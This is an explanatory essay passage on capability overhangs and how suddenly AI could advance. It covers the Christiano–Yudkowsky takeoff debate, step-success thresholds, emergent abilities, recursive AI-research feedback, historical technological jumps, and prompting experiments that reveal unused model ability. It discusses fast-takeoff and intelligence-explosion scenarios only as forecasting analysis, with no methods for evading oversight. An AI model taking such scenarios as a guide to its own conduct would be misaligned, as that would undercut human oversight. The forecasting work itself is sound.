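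The argument assumes that many people are trying to build the technology and that a worse version would be useful. If hardly anyone is trying, nobody may bother with the worse version, and the first well-funded team can leap past the hobbyists. This was Christiano's explanation for the jump in computer Go, where individual programmers had written the best programs until a large laboratory took the game on. Even then, the improvement took a few years. If the worse version is useless, nobody has a reason to build it even in a crowded field. Christiano didn't expect either condition to fail with advanced AI. He thought companies would by then be spending enormous sums on every relevant technology, leaving few easy improvements for a newcomer to find. He conceded that he would find sudden progress more likely if the industry's total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a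 single year.

In a 2021 written exchange with Yudkowsky, he also conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what AI could do, and then one day became willing. His argument about RLHF is a smaller case of the same thing, since deliberately leaving a method unused creates neglect in a field that would otherwise have none.

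Yudkowsky thought that Christiano had assumed without justification that progress is smooth by default. His main counterexample was the human brain. Evolution selected our ancestors' brains for chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, but the same brains can also build nuclear power stations. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery but come nowhere near building one. Since the genetic differences are fairly small, he concluded that some small changes to a mind give it abilities in many fields at once. An AI developer who came across such a change could also build a brain a hundred times larger by adding hardware, which evolution could not do.

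Christiano replied that evolution had never selected for engineering ability. A trait that isn't being selected for can change very quickly as a side effect of something else. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that improves its products for years without a sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, sales shoot up, but only because the company had overlooked something obvious. AI developers do want their systems to be useful, so they should find whatever makes AI more general as soon as it helps at all. Yudkowsky answered that this is a reason the human case might not apply to AI, but it isn't evidence that AI will progress more smoothly. Evolution still showed that designs of this kind exist, whatever it was selecting for.

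His other main objection was that a machine with 95% of the parts does not have 95% of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no currency had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A nuclear reactor is the clearest example. If each split atom causes 0.999 further splits on average, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 rounds less than a ten-thousandth of it is left. If each causes 1.001, the reaction is about 22,000 times larger after as many rounds. Someone who inspected only the parts of these two nearly identical reactors would not expect much difference between them.

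They also disagreed about whether there would be economic warning signs. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep weaker AI from changing much. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour helps little when approval takes years, and good machine translation doesn't remove border controls. World output might therefore stay close to its old trend until an AI could bypass the institutions altogether. Christiano thought that factories, robots, solar panels and computer hardware left plenty of room for growth and that at least some countries would allow it. He also argued that if an AI able to end the world can appear without warning, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too. Yudkowsky didn't accept this, because he expected the most powerful systems to be research prototypes that nobody had yet tried to sell.

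Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to settle their disagreement with a bet and mostly failed. Christiano predicted that Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had released that summer, would earn under $10 million a year at first and then roughly double its income each year. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. Christiano's theory is easier to disprove because it rules out large jumps in crowded fields. Yudkowsky's is compatible with almost any course of events before the decisive one, so it is hard to test in time to be useful, but that isn't evidence that it's false.

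AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mostly agrees with Christiano. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. It finds none of the arguments convincing enough to expect a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, where such jumps are very rare, but it considers the question open. The human brain remains a difficulty for this approach, because the rarity of large jumps in other technologies is weak evidence about AI if general intelligence is an exception.

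If Christiano is right that neglect causes jumps, underestimating AI is dangerous in itself, because the people who would have built the intermediate versions work on other things. If Yudkowsky is right that a missing insight causes them, everyone can judge existing systems accurately and still be surprised by a jump, so demonstrating what those systems can do would help much less.

### Thresholds

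A model can improve steadily and still go from useless to useful rather quickly. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes occur independently. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, it finishes the job with probability *p*²⁰. At 90% per step it succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. The table shows results for shorter and longer jobs.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
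|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An employer with a 100-step job sees almost no improvement when a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, but a large one when it rises from 95% to 99.9%. Jobs of different lengths become feasible at different times. A model with a per-step success rate of *p* can finish a job of ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps half the time, which is about 7 steps at 90%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in errors makes the manageable job about ten times longer. Across an economy with jobs of every length, this looks like steady expansion, and it mainly surprises people who watch a single job.

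The assumptions that mistakes are independent and that nobody can repair them are both strong. If a scaffold tests the work and fixes nine out of ten errors, the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of finishing a 20-step job rises from 12% to 82% without any change to the model. Thresholds can therefore magnify an elicitation gap. A modest piece of ordinary software may be the only difference between a model that fails most of the time and one that an employer can use.

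*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested how accuracy on single steps translates into success on long tasks. It gave language models the plan and the facts for a long, simple task, so they only had to execute it. Larger models kept going for many more steps, even when smaller ones were already nearly perfect on a single step. But models became more likely to make mistakes when they could see their own earlier errors. Greater size alone didn't fix this, although training models to reason before answering did. When errors make further errors more likely, a formula that treats them as independent overestimates success on long tasks, and fixing the problem can produce a larger jump than the formula predicts.

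The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about how abilities appear as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems, while the version with 13 billion scored sharply higher. Wei also compiled the list of 137 abilities that led Jack Clark to write about a capability overhang.

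In response, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the apparent jumps come from how the tests are scored. Arithmetic tests usually give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so a model has to get every part right, as in the 20-step job. When the researchers instead counted how many parts of GPT-3's answers were wrong, the scores improved smoothly with model size. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. The researchers also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

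Strict scoring was a good explanation for many of the graphs, but the jumps still matter. A customer who needs the right total on an invoice gets no benefit from a number that is mostly correct. Wei and colleagues had warned that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement, but thought it couldn't be the whole explanation. Later experiments suggest that they were partly right. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their prediction error in pretraining fell below a certain level, even when the tests were scored on a smooth scale.

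Chance may also make progress look more abrupt than it is. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small models of each size, varying only their random starting point. On some tasks, each model either learned the skill or didn't, and the share that learned it rose steadily with size. A developer who trained only one model of each size would see the skill appear suddenly. By 2025, researchers had shown that some apparent jumps came from the scoring and others from luck in training, while some remained when the scoring changed.

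A delay by itself changes when AI crosses a threshold, but not how high the threshold is or how much becomes possible beyond it. If people ignored AI for two years and progress then resumed at its old rate, a 20-step job would become feasible two years late, but just as quickly as it would have without the delay. The threshold produces a bigger shock after a delay only if something else, such as hardware that accumulated in the meantime, makes AI improve faster as it crosses.

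### AI that speeds up AI research

The remaining mechanism can produce sudden change even if nothing was held back beforehand. On Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that AI would take about three years, and probably between one and five, to go from doubling what people can get done to making human work obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would say there was a good chance of it taking only one month.

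Part of his reasoning doesn't depend on feedback. He said that the cost of getting a given result from AI tends to halve in about a year, but that this makes little difference to the world while AI does little of the work. Suppose that AI contributes 1% as much as people do and that its contribution doubles every year. In the first year, total output grows by about 1%. By the end of the sixth year, AI contributes 64% as much as people, and in the seventh year total output grows by 39%. Output grows slowly for several years and then quickly, even though AI improves at the same rate throughout.

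Feedback begins when AI systems do some of the work of AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's model of this process, in which programs first help a little with coding, later help choose the settings for experiments, and eventually do most of the research. Each stage takes less time than the one before. No single discovery is necessary, and the process may be continuous throughout, but its last part could still go by very fast.

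Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do all AI research, better software alone could plausibly make progress accelerate on a fixed stock of hardware, though more chips would speed it up further. The outcome depends on whether AI gets better at finding new ideas faster than they get harder to find. Yudkowsky's *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had earlier described the key issue similarly, as the return on reinvesting thought in producing better thinkers.

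Let *k* measure this return as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its quality. Each doubling in quality then takes 2^(1/*k* − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first takes a year and *k* is 1, every doubling takes a year, so ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, take ten years. If *k* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and all ten take 3.3 years. If *k* is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before, and all ten take more than a thousand years. Feedback exists in all three cases, but it produces an explosion only when *k* is above 1.

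The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that predictions of an explosion rest on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas tend to become harder to find, and a process with many parts moves only as fast as its slowest part. Sandberg's point about serial steps also applies here, since a million artificial researchers may still have to wait for one experiment to finish. The formula above leaves out that waiting, so its 3.3 years is too short for any given *k*. Forethought's argument still holds if the experiments needed are small enough, or if AI can learn more from fewer of them.

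Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes the sudden emergence of very capable AI from explosive progress afterward. Either could happen without the other. AI might take decades to reach human level and then improve itself rapidly, or it might emerge suddenly and then improve slowly because the remaining ideas were hard.

Stored potential mostly helps explain sudden emergence, and it is limited in size. The extra growth stops once developers are using all the idle chips or every user knows the better prompt. Feedback can continue as long as its returns stay high, because each improvement helps produce the next. Stored potential and feedback can also combine. In the simple formula, the 32-fold stock of hardware from a ten-year delay divides all the waiting times by 32, at least until experiments become the slowest part. An overhang that looks manageable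 alone could therefore be much more serious if it opens just as AI begins to do its own research.

### What would tell the mechanisms apart

The years before and after a jump are more informative about its cause than its date or size, which are poor clues because any of these mechanisms can produce a sharp rise on a graph.

If hardware has been stored up, there should be chips sitting idle or doing other work before a breakthrough, and the growth afterward should come from switching them to the new work. Once those chips are in use, progress should slow to about the rate at which manufacturers make new ones. Longer delays should also produce larger jumps, which makes this the best mechanism for Christiano's purposes and the easiest to refute.

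One way to test whether neglect explains a jump is to count the people and money in the field beforehand. A large jump by the first well-funded team fits Christiano's account well. A jump of the same size in a field where many rich companies had been trying the same thing for years would count against his account and suggest that an insight had been missing. If neglect was the cause, rivals should catch up soon after they start spending, though they might also catch up quickly if the insight was easy to copy.

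If a threshold caused the apparent jump, measuring older models' success on each step should show smooth improvement throughout that period. Models should also have become able to do shorter jobs before longer ones. If a model became able to do jobs of 5, 20 and 100 steps in the same week, the jump would need another explanation.

If AI is speeding up AI research, doubling times should keep getting shorter even while the number of researchers and chips stays the same. Those numbers need to stay constant because a rush of investment into a neglected field also shortens doubling times for a while. A laboratory could test for feedback more directly by taking AI tools away from randomly chosen research teams. If those teams kept working at nearly the same speed, AI wouldn't yet be responsible for much of the acceleration.

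One explanation may not be enough for the late discovery of step-by-step prompting. Wei and colleagues found that asking for intermediate steps only began to beat ordinary prompting in models trained with about 10²³ operations. This fits a threshold and supports Christiano's view that the technique caught on when models became good enough for it. But GPT-3's training run was already about three times that size. A threshold can explain why nobody found the technique useful with much smaller models, but not the nineteen months between GPT-3 and the technique's publication.

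## The historical record of sudden advances

The histories of older technologies are longer than AI's and give some idea of how often progress jumps. The widest study of them is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. The group kept extending it until 2020.

### A search for jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for good ideas, and searching Google Images for graphs with a sudden rise. The researchers then chose things to measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and looked for historical data. They finished examining 38 trends and left about fifty suggestions unexamined or only partly examined.

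The researchers measured a jump as the years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, minus the years that had passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new machine takes it to 800, the gain of 200 is worth 100 years of progress, and subtracting the five years that have passed gives a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump of at least 100 years large, and called it robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand out.

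Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events produced all of these jumps, which accounted for about 14% of all progress in an average trend.

| Event | Date | What it improved | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1850s | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
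| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
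| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Four of the ten events made it faster to get something across the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that an ocean might produce jumps because a vehicle can't affect the record until it has the range to cross. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at up to 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the record ocean liner six years later, but it couldn't fly far. Aircraft got faster every year without affecting the Atlantic record. By 1919 they could cover the 1,600 or so miles, and the first one across was about four times as fast as the best liner. The missile followed the same pattern,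 and Grace thinks that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump. In both cases the range threshold explains the jump without anyone having underestimated the technology.

Other jumps happened because someone wanted something that earlier builders had seen no reason to make. The Paris Gun, built to frighten Parisians, fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. This kind of unused potential is hardly a worrying overhang, because the people who left it unused had mostly judged its value correctly.

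Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for the kind of sudden advance people fear from AI. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight. The first atomic bombs were then about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By the time physicists understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project. Yudkowsky and Christiano treat late insights and sudden rushes of spending as rival causes of jumps, but both contributed to this one.

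Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. There are also clear exceptions. Nobody built anything taller than the great pyramids for nearly four thousand years, and it took about forty years to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

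The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. The choice of measure also matters a great deal. Nuclear weapons are 7,000 years ahead of the trend in power per unit of weight, but they don't clearly improve on ordinary explosives in power per dollar. If the growth in ship size was accelerating, as the data suggest, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a forum post, objected to people who make historical jumps disappear by picking the time window and measure to fit a story, though people can also create jumps this way.

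The method also misses sudden catch-up growth, which matters for Christiano's argument. If a record rises by 2 a year, stands still for ten years and then rises by 20 in a week, the formula gives a jump of zero, because the new record is where the old trend would have put it. The study therefore gives some evidence about how often technologies leap ahead of their trends, but very little about how often they suddenly return to them after a delay.

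Individual cases are more useful for that. Three from AI are reasonably well documented, and the same questions apply to each: what had built up unused, who had underestimated it, whether progress slowed in the meantime, and whether progress later passed the old trend or only returned to it.

### Chess programs on old computers

In May 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed for chess, but with better software a home computer might have been enough.

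Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, used Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, to test whether better software could have matched Kasparov on older computers. He ran 10,000 simulated matches between Stockfish, slower versions of itself and some older programs, and varied how many positions Stockfish could examine. He then worked out which old computers could examine that many in a tournament game. He estimated that Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level, an Elo rating of about 2850, on a 100 MHz desktop processor that went on sale in 1994, three years before Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue.

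A year later, Hippke revised the estimate, replacing a general measure of old processors' speed with the speeds at which people had actually run Stockfish on them. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Stockfish reaches Kasparov's level on a good home computer of 1997, while the programs available at the time didn't reach it on home computers until about 2006. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* also gives 2006 as the year when the top program's rating passed the highest human rating. So the better software would have brought Kasparov's level to home computers about nine years earlier. It would have brought forward the first defeat of a champion only if somebody had run it on a larger machine, which Hippke didn't test.

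The size of the gap depends on the computer's speed. Reducing Stockfish's search sixteenfold from 17.5 million positions per move lowered its rating by 97 points, while a fourfold reduction from 17,100 positions lowered it by 536. No software can do much on a slow enough computer, and Hippke found in his first study that the gap narrowed for the home computers of the 1980s.

Later software may have changed that. A chess enthusiast who writes as EvilNalu describes a test of Stockfish 17.1 in Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025). Running on a tiny computer at 2,200 positions a second, Stockfish easily beat a program that had drawn a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. EvilNalu then slowed it down until it started losing. It performed at a rating of about 2750 at the equivalent of 50 positions a second, and about 2900 at 100. A typical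 1989 processor might manage 350 positions a second. But this version of Stockfish contains a neural network, and EvilNalu doubted that anyone could get it to run on a machine that old.

In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, Zhukov (2025) posted the result of a contest between Fruit, a strong program from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish. Fruit lost heavily despite having 1,000 times as much time. Another programmer, Christopher Whittington, objected that people were confusing better ideas with ideas that only became possible once computers had plenty of memory and speed. He guessed that most of the progress in software came from the second kind.

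The way programmers develop Stockfish supports him. They test changes by having the program play thousands of fast games against itself. By Hippke's figures, a good home processor from 2021 examines about 560 times as many positions a second as one from 1999, so a day's testing would have taken about a year and a half in 1999. The old machines could have run the finished program, but developing it on them would have been very difficult. Estimates of what old hardware could do with future software therefore exaggerate what anyone at the time could have made it do.

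In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke also compared the contributions of hardware and software by matching the 2013 version of Stockfish against the 2021 version. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the new one, but processors had become only about 8 times as fast. Better software accounted for between 50% and 70% of the improvement, depending on which rating list he used. He ran only fast games but expected slower ones to give similar results.

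Computing power had built up in chess, and it's hard to name anyone who underestimated it. Programmers competed for titles and customers, and they would have used better methods if they had known them. Progress didn't slow down either. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in the rating of the best program between 1984 and 2018. The largest, equal to four years, came in 2008, when the organisation that compiles the ratings introduced faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program appeared.

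Chess therefore had a large compute overhang for years without a sudden jump in playing strength. Programmers used each improvement as they found it, as Christiano would expect in a crowded field. The case is weaker evidence about a deliberate pause, because chess programmers never took one. If they had all stopped work in 1997 and somebody had then released Stockfish 8 in 2016, ratings would have jumped that year instead of rising gradually.

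### Image recognition and AlexNet

ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs that researchers released in 2009. In an annual contest that began the next year, programs had to assign each picture to one of 1,000 categories. A picture counted as an error only if all five of a program's guesses were wrong.

The best ImageNet program of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*. The 2011 winner had an error rate of about 26%. In 2012, a University of Toronto team entered AlexNet, a neural network it had trained on two gaming graphics cards. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives AlexNet's error rate as 16.4%, while the other study gives 15.3%. Every other team that year had an error rate of at least 25%.

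AlexNet was based on an old method, the convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over a picture. Researchers had built a well-known one, LeNet, by 1998. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) show that the winners of 2010 and 2011 both used support vector machines, a different technique that sorts examples by drawing a boundary between categories. This is fairly good evidence that the field had neglected neural networks for this task, though it doesn't show whether the other teams had tried them and given up or had never tried them.

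The network design, graphics cards and labelled pictures that AlexNet needed were all available together for only about three of the fourteen years, and an overhang of this sort can't begin until the last ingredient arrives. A network as large as AlexNet needed far more labelled pictures than earlier contests had provided, and ImageNet's creators took two years to get them labelled through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

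AI Impacts calculated that AlexNet was 3 years ahead of the earlier trend in the error rate, 4 years ahead on a logarithmic scale, where halving the errors always counts as the same amount of progress, and 6 years ahead in the reciprocal of the error rate. None of these reaches ten years, so AI Impacts doesn't count AlexNet as a jump. But the earlier trend was too short to show much, because the contest had existed for just two years and the best error rate had fallen by only about 2 percentage points in that time. To be ten years ahead in the raw error rate, AlexNet would have had to make almost no errors, although the better of two people who labelled the pictures by hand got 5.1% wrong.

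The ImageNet record also can't show whether neglect slowed the field beforehand. The error rate fell two points between 2010 and 2011, which looks slow next to what followed, but there are no ImageNet results from before 2010 to compare it with. Later winners, by then using neural networks, cut the error rate to about 12% in 2013, 7% in 2014 and under 4% in 2015. That is far faster than between 2010 and 2011, so progress went well beyond the old trend, as far as that trend can be measured.

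Of the three cases, AlexNet best supports Christiano's view that neglect leads to sudden progress. A small team made a large advance with equipment that its rivals could have bought, and the rivals quickly copied it. But the faster progress lasted for years, longer than it should have if the field was only catching up after about three years of neglect. Better hardware and many new researchers probably contributed, and the contest results don't separate their effects.

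### Text, chips and office computers before 2022

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, remembers being startled by how quickly the World Wide Web went from an obscure technical standard to a household name. He later concluded that it spread so fast because its ingredients were already in place. The same was true of language models before ChatGPT made them famous in 2022.

People had spent decades putting text on the internet for reasons unrelated to AI. GPT-3's training text came to perhaps 225 billion words, which would have taken about 900,000 years of work to commission from people writing 1,000 words a day. Chip makers had built their factories to supply phones, games and ordinary data centres. Offices already had computers and internet connections, so a new AI product could reach millions of workers without anyone installing new machines.

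These stocks have different effects on growth. Developers can copy text almost for free, but the supply is limited. With chips, AI companies can take a growing share of production until they are using all of it, and by 2026 developers were complaining of a shortage. If AI uses 1% of the world's suitable chips and its use triples every year while total production stays the same, it will use all of them after 4.2 years. After that, AI can grow only as fast as chip production. Until then, growth looks steady even though it depends on spare capacity. A large stock can therefore produce a long boom followed by a slowdown, which is easier to prepare for than a sudden leap.

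Investors and most developers seem to have underestimated what these resources could do together. Nine months after Jones predicted projects far larger than GPT-3, there was no public sign of one. But they had missed the opportunity for a few years at most, because no network design as good as GPT-3's existed before 2017. The text and the chips had been accumulating for much longer, but nobody could have used them in this way without such a design.

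There is little evidence that progress slowed in the meantime. Nine months without a larger public project may reflect doubt among investors, or just the time it takes to plan and run such a project. It is even harder to say whether the later boom made up for lost time, because ready supplies of text, chips and office computers would have allowed fast growth with or without an earlier delay.

These stocks grew whether or not anyone was interested in AI, which would make a delay riskier. A reader of the AI Impacts blog argued that many technologies don't develop a hardware overhang because they are limited by research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates if everyone stops that research. AI may be different if computing power is what limits it, since chips will keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a reason to be careful about applying the history of bridges and telegraphs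 to AI.

### Gaps that stayed open after everyone had noticed

The transatlantic telegraph is a counterexample, because the delay followed a well-publicized demonstration. In 1858 a cable carried messages between Europe and North America, and New York celebrated with a parade on Broadway. The cable failed after about a month. People knew by then that telegraphs could work under an ocean as well as on land, but the next working cable took eight years.

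Grace attributes most of that delay to a lack of support. One man, Cyrus Field, seems to have led all five attempts, raised money repeatedly and put in a good deal of his own. In the final year the new cable broke after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it, and the crew lost the end in the sea. The backers had to form another company before they could try again. The first cable had also been only a partial success. It took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

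During those eight years messages went by ship again. When the second cable came ashore in 1866, people were sending telegrams within about a day, and AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 1,335 years of progress. A delay after a famous demonstration can therefore end in a sudden change for users, even without a rush of investment.

Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, a machine for taking the seeds out of cotton, spread much more gradually. People seem to have kept using other methods for at least sixty years. American cotton production was growing just as fast before the machine as after it, although popular history credits the gin with transforming the industry. Some people may have had good reasons to keep their old equipment, so their slowness to switch doesn't show how long the real gap between the gin's potential and its use lasted.

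Penicillin gives a similar result, even though researchers neglected it for about a decade after Fleming's discovery, which should make it a good candidate for a jump. AI Impacts examined US deaths from syphilis, one of the diseases penicillin treats best, and found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used the drug widely. An earlier treatment was much more unpleasant but worked about as well for patients who took it. AI Impacts didn't check other infections, where the alternatives may have been worse.

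Christiano argues that spending grows unusually fast once people notice that they have underestimated AI. The cable and the gin suggest that this step can fail. After the parade in New York, the project still lacked money and a reliable cable, and more publicity would not have supplied either very quickly. Software is easier to distribute than two thousand miles of cable, which makes a fast response to a surprising AI model more likely, but somebody still has to buy and install expensive equipment for the largest training runs.

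### Methods that nobody remembers

These cases are a biased sample, because people write histories of neglected methods that turned out to work. After AlexNet made neural networks famous, everyone could see that the computer vision researchers of 2010 had overlooked them. Those researchers presumably overlooked many other methods too, but most of these methods probably didn't work and left a few forgotten papers or nothing at all.

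Suppose a field has 100 neglected methods, and 3 of them produce breakthroughs once somebody takes them seriously. An expert who ignored all 100 was right about 97 of them, but the textbooks will describe only the three that experts got badly wrong. Readers may therefore conclude that neglected methods usually hide great potential.

The historical record can also understate overhangs, because it leaves out methods that would work but that nobody has tried. Some present overhangs may be larger than any on record. The record also doesn't show how long a gap would have lasted if one determined person had given up. Field's investors might have waited another ten years, and the Toronto team's rivals might have found the same solution the following spring.

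A fairer test would start with a list written at the time, such as a 2005 list of methods that most image recognition researchers had dismissed. Historians could then track what became of every item and count the failures as well as the successes.

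## Experiments that find unused ability in existing models

A finished AI model is easier to study than a historical trend, because anyone who has kept its weights can run it again under different conditions. Researchers test the model in the ordinary way, then change the prompt, add a scaffold or train the model lightly, and repeat the test. The difference between the two scores estimates the elicitation gap. If the weights stay the same, any improvement must come from the model itself or from whatever the researchers put around it, but if the researchers trained the model, they also need some reason to think they didn't teach it something new.

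### One added sentence

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Adding "Let's think step by step" after each question raised a model's accuracy on the MultiArith problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on GSM8K, a harder set of arithmetic problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%. The experiment covered twelve sets of problems, and the model received two prompts for each question. The first was the question with the added sentence, and the model responded by writing out some reasoning. The second repeated the first prompt and the reasoning, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", which the model completed.

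Adding "Let's think step by step" made little difference to arithmetic problems that take only one step, and on one set of commonsense questions accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On another set, StrategyQA, it appeared to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when the researchers ended the ordinary prompt with "The answer is" instead of their usual phrase, the model scored 54.3% without step-by-step reasoning, so the low first score came from an unsuitable phrase. The phrase also mattered when they asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it. Accuracy appeared to rise from 12.8% to 91.4%, but with "The answer is" it rose from 53.8% to 87.8%. A poorly worded baseline prompt can therefore make a model seem to have more unused ability than it does. The MultiArith result holds up better, since changing the phrase only raised the starting score to 22.7%.

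The table shows how much the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, can improve on the same GSM8K problems without any change to its weights. "Voting" means the model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer.

| How researchers prompted PaLM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 12.5% |
| Solved examples showing only the answers | 17.9% |
| Question and the added sentence | 43.0% |
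| Solved examples showing the reasoning | 56.9% |
| Added sentence and voting | 70.1% |
| Examples showing the reasoning, and voting | 74.4% |

Someone who gave PaLM only the questions would have correctly reported that it solved one problem in eight, but would have badly underestimated what it could do. Getting the higher scores takes more computation, because the model has to write out its reasoning, and voting multiplies that computation by the number of answers.

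### Abilities that appear before anyone can ask for them

Kojima and colleagues studied models that were already trained, so their results don't show when a model acquired its ability. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, followed small image generators through training. They showed each generator large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked it for a small blue circle, which it had never seen. To draw one, the generator had to treat size and colour as separate properties that it could recombine.

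With ordinary requests, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others failed altogether. The researchers then tried two other methods on copies of the generators saved earlier in training. They either exaggerated the colour in the request or intervened inside the network, adding the component of its internal activity that corresponds to "blue". Both methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about 6,000 steps onward.

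Two quite different interventions started working at about 6,000 steps and not before, which suggests that they revealed an ability the generator already had rather than supplying it. The researchers also took the part of a fully trained generator that processes requests and put it into earlier copies of the same generator. Ordinary requests then started to succeed in copies from roughly 6,000 steps onward. Between 6,000 and 8,000 steps, the generators could apparently draw the picture but couldn't yet connect the request to that ability.

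In a more realistic test with photographs of celebrities, the generator never learned to respond properly to ordinary requests for a woman in a hat, even after 2 million training steps, although interventions inside the network produced such pictures. Further training therefore may or may not close the gap between what a model can produce and what ordinary prompts get from it. Most of the evidence comes from tests with coloured shapes, and Park and colleagues only hypothesise that the finding extends to generative models in general. If it holds for language models, an ability could appear quite suddenly during training without any user noticing.

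### Measuring gains in training compute

A 30-point gain on an arithmetic test is hard to compare with a 10-point gain on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores *p* on a test, and a better prompt or a scaffold raises its score to *p*\*. If a model without the improvement would need training compute *C*′ to score *p*\*, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means the improvement helped as much on that test as training with five times the compute.

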